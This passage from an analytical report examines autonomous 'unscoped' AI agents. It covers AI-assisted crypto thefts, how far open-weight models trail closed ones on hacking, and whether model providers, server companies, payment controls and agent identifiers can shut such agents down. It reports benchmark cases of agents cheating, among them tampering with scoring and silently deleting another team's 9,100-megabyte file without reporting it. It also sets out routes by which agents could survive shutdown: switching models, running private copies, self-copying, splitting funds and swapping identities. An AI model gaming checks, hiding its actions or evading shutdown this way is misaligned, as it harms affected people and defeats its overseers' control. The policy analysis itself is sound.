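The spam calculation can be extended to supervision. Let g be the amount by which a human supervisor raises the chance of success, v the money at stake and w the cost of the supervisor's time. Supervision is worth paying for if

g × v > w

If a supervisor adds one percentage point to the chance of success, supervising a $200 scam is worth $2, which pays for a few minutes of somebody's attention at most. Supervising a $6 billion theft is worth $60 million. Criminals therefore have reason to leave agents unsupervised mainly when they have many small victims, and to keep people closely involved when a single target is very valuable. This roughly matches the known cases, in which a model chatted with 25,000 people unsupervised while humans chose which companies to break into.

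The least supervised agents would be doing the smallest jobs, but "smallest" here refers to v, which is what the criminal hopes to gain, and the victim may lose far more. JadePuffer's operator perhaps earned nothing from an attack that destroyed a company's databases. If a similar agent hit a hospital, the harm to patients would not depend on the size of the ransom, and the operator would have no financial reason to supervise the agent more carefully. Cheap, careless extortion therefore seems a more plausible route to serious harm than a master criminal who sets an agent free, though the known cases fall well short of large-scale damage to the public.

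### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest theft of the year, and suspicion fell on North Korea. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* that Eric Schiffer warned the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking.

Binance published its own, more mundane account a few days later. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) calls the scheme elaborate. Binance has since rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials belonging to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews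 and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026).

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert said the theft exposed the risks of fake interviews and of poor security around AI in the workplace. The internal tool is the only part of Binance's account that clearly involves AI, because a fake interview and a tampered developer tool don't require it. Binance had an interest in how the story sounded, and the hackers could have used AI in their preparations without leaving a trace. But a team that invents job interviews to reach particular engineers is very different from someone who starts an agent and leaves it to run on its own.

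The evidence that AI was used is a little stronger for two thefts in April, which took almost $600 million in total and which observers also widely attribute to groups linked to North Korea. The Miami Herald reported that TRM Labs, another company that traces crypto payments, thought the attackers had probably used AI to select targets and design the attacks. Its investigator Nick Carlsen based this on a sudden leap in sophistication. This evidence is indirect, since a gang that had recruited better people might make the same leap. Even if he is right that AI helped to plan the thefts, that doesn't imply anyone gave an agent control of them.

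These cases give little support to the idea that criminals' unscoped agents cause the largest losses. The Binance theft points to a different danger, because the AI tool belonged to a mainstream company, not the criminals. The attack on the coding assistant Cline was similar in this respect. A thief who takes over a company's tool gets its access to the company's systems and doesn't have to build, pay for or trust his own agent. Giving agents narrow goals doesn't remove this danger unless buyers also restrict what the agents can access, because the thief brings his own goal.

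## Whether model providers, hosts and payment services can shut such agents out

Some people who take unscoped agents seriously expect them to be a permanent nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Like Boudry, they compare the agents to computer viruses, which make people lose money, time and trust but have never put civilisation at risk. Unscrupulous humans already run scams and send spam, though agents could do more of both for less money.

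This view doesn't require anyone to eliminate the agents, because agents that are rare enough are only a nuisance. Qu and colleagues concluded that central control affects how common such agents are but not whether they exist. Agents should be easier to suppress than computer viruses in one respect, which is that a virus runs on its victim's machine for free, while an agent needs a computer for its scaffold, a model to answer its calls and money to pay for both. Several kinds of company might therefore be able to refuse it, although an agent that loses its server can look for another one.

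### How far open-weight models trail

A model provider can stop an agent only if the agent's deployer has no good alternative. The main alternative is an open-weight model, so providers' power to stop agents depends largely on how far these models trail the best closed ones, which customers can use only through services the developers control.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

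Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and puts the lag at about 4.4 months. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so at any given time they can handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. When a closed model can do a 12-hour job, an open-weight one can do a job of about seven hours. Mozilla also estimates that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla is an advocate of open-source software, though, and trends measured over such a short period often change.

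For serious harm, a model's hacking ability matters more than its average ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

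CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, agreed about GLM-5.2's hacking ability but found its overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed the next version, GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
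| Epoch AI | Overall index | Best available, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI concluded that the hacking gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. Barry's later figure suggests the gap may not be narrowing steadily. Two closed models made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match them.

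A deployer who lost access to closed models in December 2026 would therefore fall back to roughly what those models could do between May and September, which is a fairly small handicap. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 already equalled Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. Open-weight models can also do much worse things than cancel a reservation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

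### The cost of a private copy

The best open-weight models are still expensive to run privately. If a terabyte-sized model needs eight specialised processors, each rented for $3 an hour, keeping it available all month would cost about $17,500. Compressing it to a quarter of its size might reduce that to $4,400, probably with some loss of quality. A criminal gang or a group of hobbyists sharing the machine could pay this, but few people would spend that much on a single agent that writes blog posts.

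A smaller model on a home computer is more realistic. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year or less. If that is still true, a good home computer can now run a model about as capable as the leading models of December 2025. OpenClaw was a few weeks old then, and it became famous running on models of that generation. A small model that matches a leading model's benchmark score may still be less reliable over several days of work, so the agent would probably be somewhat worse.

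Most people would find it easier to pay a company to run an open-weight model for them. AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, an attack simulation of 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An agent that does little except respond to its heartbeat might use 58 million tokens in four months, which at the same average prices would cost about $49 with Claude, $27 with GLM-5.2 and 69 cents with DeepSeek.

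The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, but a deployer who runs it through a hosting company still depends on that company. The host can close the deployer's account. For example, OpenClaw's 6.95 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter passed through that one company's service, whichever of the 390 models received them.

There seems to be no reliable count of how many hobbyist agents use closed models, hosted open-weight models or private copies. The evidence suggests that most use some company's service. Automaton's documentation lists four models, three of them closed, and OpenClaw's installer looks for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions as well as local models. But this evidence would miss private copies, which don't appear in any company's usage figures.

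### What model providers can refuse

The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, block some requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses all these options once it releases the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. AISI met little resistance when it tested open-weight models, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

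Restrictions on closed models have some effect. Anthropic shut down the criminal operations it described in September, but some had lasted for weeks, and several used stolen access keys, so banning a paying customer would not have stopped them. Those operations were plainly illegal, whereas a hobbyist's agent with a foolish goal usually breaks no rule, and its calls to the model may look just like those of a company's customer-service agent. A provider that blocked every customer with an always-on agent would lose a lot of legitimate business.

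Providers also have little commercial reason to shut these agents out, since those that charge by the token earn more when agents run nonstop. OpenClaw has been one of the largest sources of traffic on OpenRouter, and OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator and agreed to sponsor the foundation that runs it. So far, providers have mostly competed to supply such agents, though they would probably act quickly if the agents caused a scandal.

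If providers excluded unscoped agents, they might push some of them towards worse models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of its runs.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the rest of the range, which ended with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, achieving the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

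The four open-weight models in the test, from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, while Anthropic's two best models each cheated in 4.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the open-weight models were among the worst, but that two closed models did even worse. Closed models therefore don't always cheat less, and a deployer's choice among closed models matters a great deal.

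The numbers are imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The rankings also change with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in web pages and files, while attackers nearly always succeeded against an Nvidia model. Cheating on a task is also different from harming a stranger, although the deleted file shows how cheating can lead to harm.

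Suppose a provider bans 1,000 unscoped agents that cheat in 4.1% of runs. Half the owners give up, and the other 500 switch to an open-weight model that cheats in 16.6%. If each agent does one job, the number of jobs with cheating rises from 41 to 83. At these rates, the ban reduces cheating only if more than three-quarters of the owners give up. Many casual hobbyists probably would, because switching takes some effort and the new model might work less well. Owners with strong reasons to run an unscoped agent would be the most likely to switch.

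Governments could try to restrict open-weight models instead. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. The White House has a voluntary system for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it does not seem to cover open-weight ones. A ban would not remove the copies people already have, and it would take useful tools from defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, considers this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

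### Servers and software

Server companies can stop an agent by turning off its machine. This works well when they know about the agent and it runs at an ordinary hosting company. But an agent that does nothing obviously illegal is hard to notice, because it uses little computing power itself and looks like any other web program that sends requests to a model.

One suggestion is for server companies to look for machines that call models unusually often and then check them for dangerous behaviour. This would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 such machines run unscoped agents. A test that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others would pick out 90 machines with unscoped agents and 999 without them. Somebody would have to investigate all 1,089, because if the company turned them off automatically, more than nine in ten of the customers it cut off would have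 done nothing wrong.

The method also misses agents that don't use a server company. Many OpenClaw owners run theirs on a computer at home, where only the internet provider is in a similar position, and it sees mostly encrypted traffic. Distributed networks, in which many people lend out their machines, have no single operator who could turn an agent off. But agents that copy themselves would usually have to rent machines, so pressure on server companies should limit their spread more than it limits hobbyists.

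Somebody could also, in principle, use a software flaw to disable thousands of agents at once, and researchers found many flaws in OpenClaw soon after it became popular. But the project released a new version about every two days during its first 230 days, so owners who update will not be vulnerable for long. If a flaw were deliberately preserved, criminals could use it to take over the same agents. Breaking into a stranger's computer to switch off an agent is also generally illegal, unless a court or the law has authorised the police to do it.

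The makers of a scaffold can achieve more by changing its defaults. If OpenClaw shipped with tighter spending limits, most owners would probably leave them in place. Anybody who had decided to run an agent without limits could still edit the code to remove them.

### Payments and the spammers' banks

The history of spam suggests that payment may be a better point of control than servers. A spam business could survive on one sale per 12.5 million emails, but it still needed a way to take the money. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues followed the links in spam to the shops behind them and bought goods to find out which companies each sale depended on. The shops used many web addresses and servers, which they could replace cheaply. But a handful of banks handled the card payments for 95% of the medicines, imitation luxury goods and software that the spam advertised, and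 finding a new bank took much longer than finding a new server.

A crypto payment between two wallets doesn't go through a bank, and Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a wallet at the network level. So, unlike a spammer, an agent that sells to people who pay in crypto, or steals from them, doesn't depend on a bank account that could be closed.

However, the agent still has to spend the money on a model and usually a server, and without a card or bank account it can buy these only from companies that accept crypto. Qu and colleagues name two services that accept crypto for access to models, including OpenRouter, and say that a growing number of server companies accept it too. If agents depend on only a few such companies, regulators could require those companies to identify their customers, much as card networks could put pressure on the spammers' banks. This would become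 harder as more companies joined the market, and it would not stop an agent with a private model.

Issuers of the main stablecoins can also block an agent's payments by freezing the coins in its wallet, which they can't do with bitcoin. Most payments by agents currently use stablecoins because their steady value keeps the price of a 20-cent article from changing overnight.

Payment controls might mostly stop harmless agents, though. Sami, the agent that sold essays, harmed nobody with them, but it depended on an online shop and on a human who set up its payments, so a payment company could have quickly ended its income. A scam that takes crypto directly from its victims avoids that kind of control. Most unscoped agents also rely on subsidies, and a deployer's card payment for an agent's server looks like any other hosting payment.

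Regulators have so far concentrated on crypto exchanges. A law that the European Union adopted in 2024 bans them from keeping anonymous accounts from July 2027. The ban doesn't cover wallets whose holders keep their own keys, and an agent can create such a wallet for itself. But the ban might still make it harder for an agent to turn its crypto into euros.

Qu and colleagues consider going further by giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal status, somewhat like a company's. People could then sue an agent, courts could fine it and freeze its funds, and the law could require it to carry insurance. Because a deployer could blame the agent and keep the profits, Qu and colleagues would also hold responsible anyone who substantially helped to deploy the agent or benefited from it. The plan makes most sense for agents with assets to lose. An agent with $22 in its wallet has little reason to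 buy insurance, and a victim would recover almost nothing from it.

### Identifiers for agents

Freezing an agent's money or banning it from a service requires a way to recognise the agent. The American policy writer who considers self-sovereign agents inevitable wants each agent to have a permanent, unique identifier, similar to an American Social Security number. If a person's agent ordered a product, the seller could see that it was an agent and that a particular person was responsible for it. Agents without an owner would also have identifiers. Those that committed crimes would be blacklisted and lose their assets, and the rest could work and trade.

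The writer thinks a total ban would push ownerless agents into crime, and compares it to the war on drugs, which made many of the problems around drugs worse. A system of identifiers would instead give agents an incentive to obey the law and allow narrower restrictions. For example, ownerless agents might be allowed to sell translations but not to buy houses or operate a bulldozer over the internet.

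This argument holds only if honest work pays enough to keep an agent running, and the agents that have tried to support themselves so far have mostly failed to find customers. Being legal would not have brought Sami more readers. A ban would also deter some people from deploying such agents, especially companies and hobbyists with a reputation to protect. The comparison with drugs is still useful, because a ban would deter careful people most.

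It is also unclear what the identifier should identify. One option is to attach it to the model or model family, so that if one agent commits a serious crime, every ownerless agent on that model loses access to legal markets. AI systems will soon do much of the research at AI companies, and the policy writer hopes this threat would give them a reason to make their successors behave well. But this rule would also punish many harmless agents, and someone could get a rival's model banned by committing crimes with it.

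The other option is to identify each agent. An agent can change its identity more easily than a person can, because it is a set of text files that anyone can copy and edit, and it can change models overnight. Its identifier would belong to whoever held the key that proved it, and after a ban that person could apply for a new one with the same files. A blacklist therefore works only if a new identifier costs more than the agent can gain before its next ban. If a scam agent makes $500 from each identity, a $1 registration fee won't stop it, but a $1,000 deposit probably would. That deposit would also exclude most hobbyists, and all the honest agents whose accounts are public.

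Several schemes for identifying agents already exist. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, explains that websites have traditionally relied on bots to identify themselves honestly and obey a file of voluntary instructions. With Web Bot Auth, a company instead signs its agents' requests with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public list. OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard have adopted this kind of signature. Another scheme, CAIP-122, lets an agent prove it controls a crypto wallet, so it can build a reputation under that address. The payment standard x402 now includes CAIP-122.

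Srinivasan suggests that a wallet signature can show which user authorised an agent. That seems too strong, because the signature proves only that somebody or something had the key. Linking the key to a person requires a separate check, which wallets were partly designed to avoid.

Her legal argument is stronger. In 2021 the US Supreme Court decided that liability under the main computer-crime law depends on whether someone got past a barrier, not on whether they broke a website's written rules. Requiring a valid signature creates a clearer barrier than posting a request that bots stay away. An agent that forged a signature or bypassed the check would also leave evidence for a court. But the court would still need a defendant, and the deployers who cause the most trouble are the least likely to register.

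A website could refuse every agent without a recognised signature. This might work well, because an agent that can't open an account, read a page or place an order is of little use. Srinivasan warns that it could also create a cartel, in which a few large companies decide which agents may use the web. She wants simple registration and exemptions for small developers, but those exemptions would cover many of the hobbyists whose agents cause concern, so making them generous would weaken the control.

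So far, these schemes barely cover ownerless agents. *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, July 2026) reviews the main proposals for agent identity and finds that one requires a person or organisation to be responsible for every agent, while the others do not specify how an ownerless agent could register and get paid. Morrison proposes that such an agent should pay a fee to enter itself in a public record that nobody can alter. Other parties would then pay to look up the entry, and the agent would receive a share.

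Morrison's rules are meant to prevent an agent from making money by paying itself, and they let an operator cancel the agent's right to earn without deleting the record. The proposal is one person's draft, not an official standard. It expires in January 2027, and the software is still in development. The policy writer says nobody is close to putting the larger plan in place and doubts that Americans would trust the government to run it. The plan would also have to protect anonymous speech by humans, which makes the design much harder.

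### Whether partial suppression makes the problem worse

All these measures would leave some agents running, and Boudry's comparison with antibiotics suggests that these would be the hardest to remove. Some people who expect agents to copy themselves think that partial suppression could be worse than doing nothing, because the survivors would multiply into a population that resists the measures from the start.

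Cheap copying makes this more plausible. An agent with enough money for 500 million tokens could put it all into one copy, or start 100 copies with enough for 5 million tokens each. If a thief emptied one of the 100 wallets, the other 99 copies would carry on. Spreading money this way would be wasteful, but the agents could quickly fill any gap left by a partial crackdown.

Even if some agents survive a crackdown and multiply, removing the others should reduce harm in the meantime. If a crackdown removes 90% of agents, total harm falls unless the survivors do, on average, at least ten times as much damage as agents did before. An agent might survive because its hosting company ignores complaints, which makes it harder to remove but no better at fraud. If the survivors doubled every 60 days, the population would take about 200 days to recover, and defenders could use that time to fix vulnerabilities.

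The resistance argument is strongest when defenders use one measure at a time. Suppose 10,000 agents face three measures, each of which 1% of them can survive. If defenders apply the first measure alone, 100 agents remain, and these can grow back to 10,000 before defenders apply the second. If all three start together, and surviving one doesn't change an agent's chance of surviving the others, the expected number of survivors is 0.01. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for the same reason. This suggests that model providers, server companies and payment services should prepare a joint response before they need it, though I know of no sign in the published proposals that they have done so.

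The argument also assumes that the agents produce their own successors, but at present people start nearly all of them. These people also adapt to bans by changing models or server companies, but many lose interest instead, which does not produce deployers who are harder to shut out.

A deployer who runs an open-weight model at home and pays the electricity bill can avoid model providers, server companies and controls on the agent's money all at once. Websites could still refuse the agent, but outsiders could not easily shut it down. One person can keep such an agent running for years, but running a thousand copies around the clock would require someone to buy many more machines.
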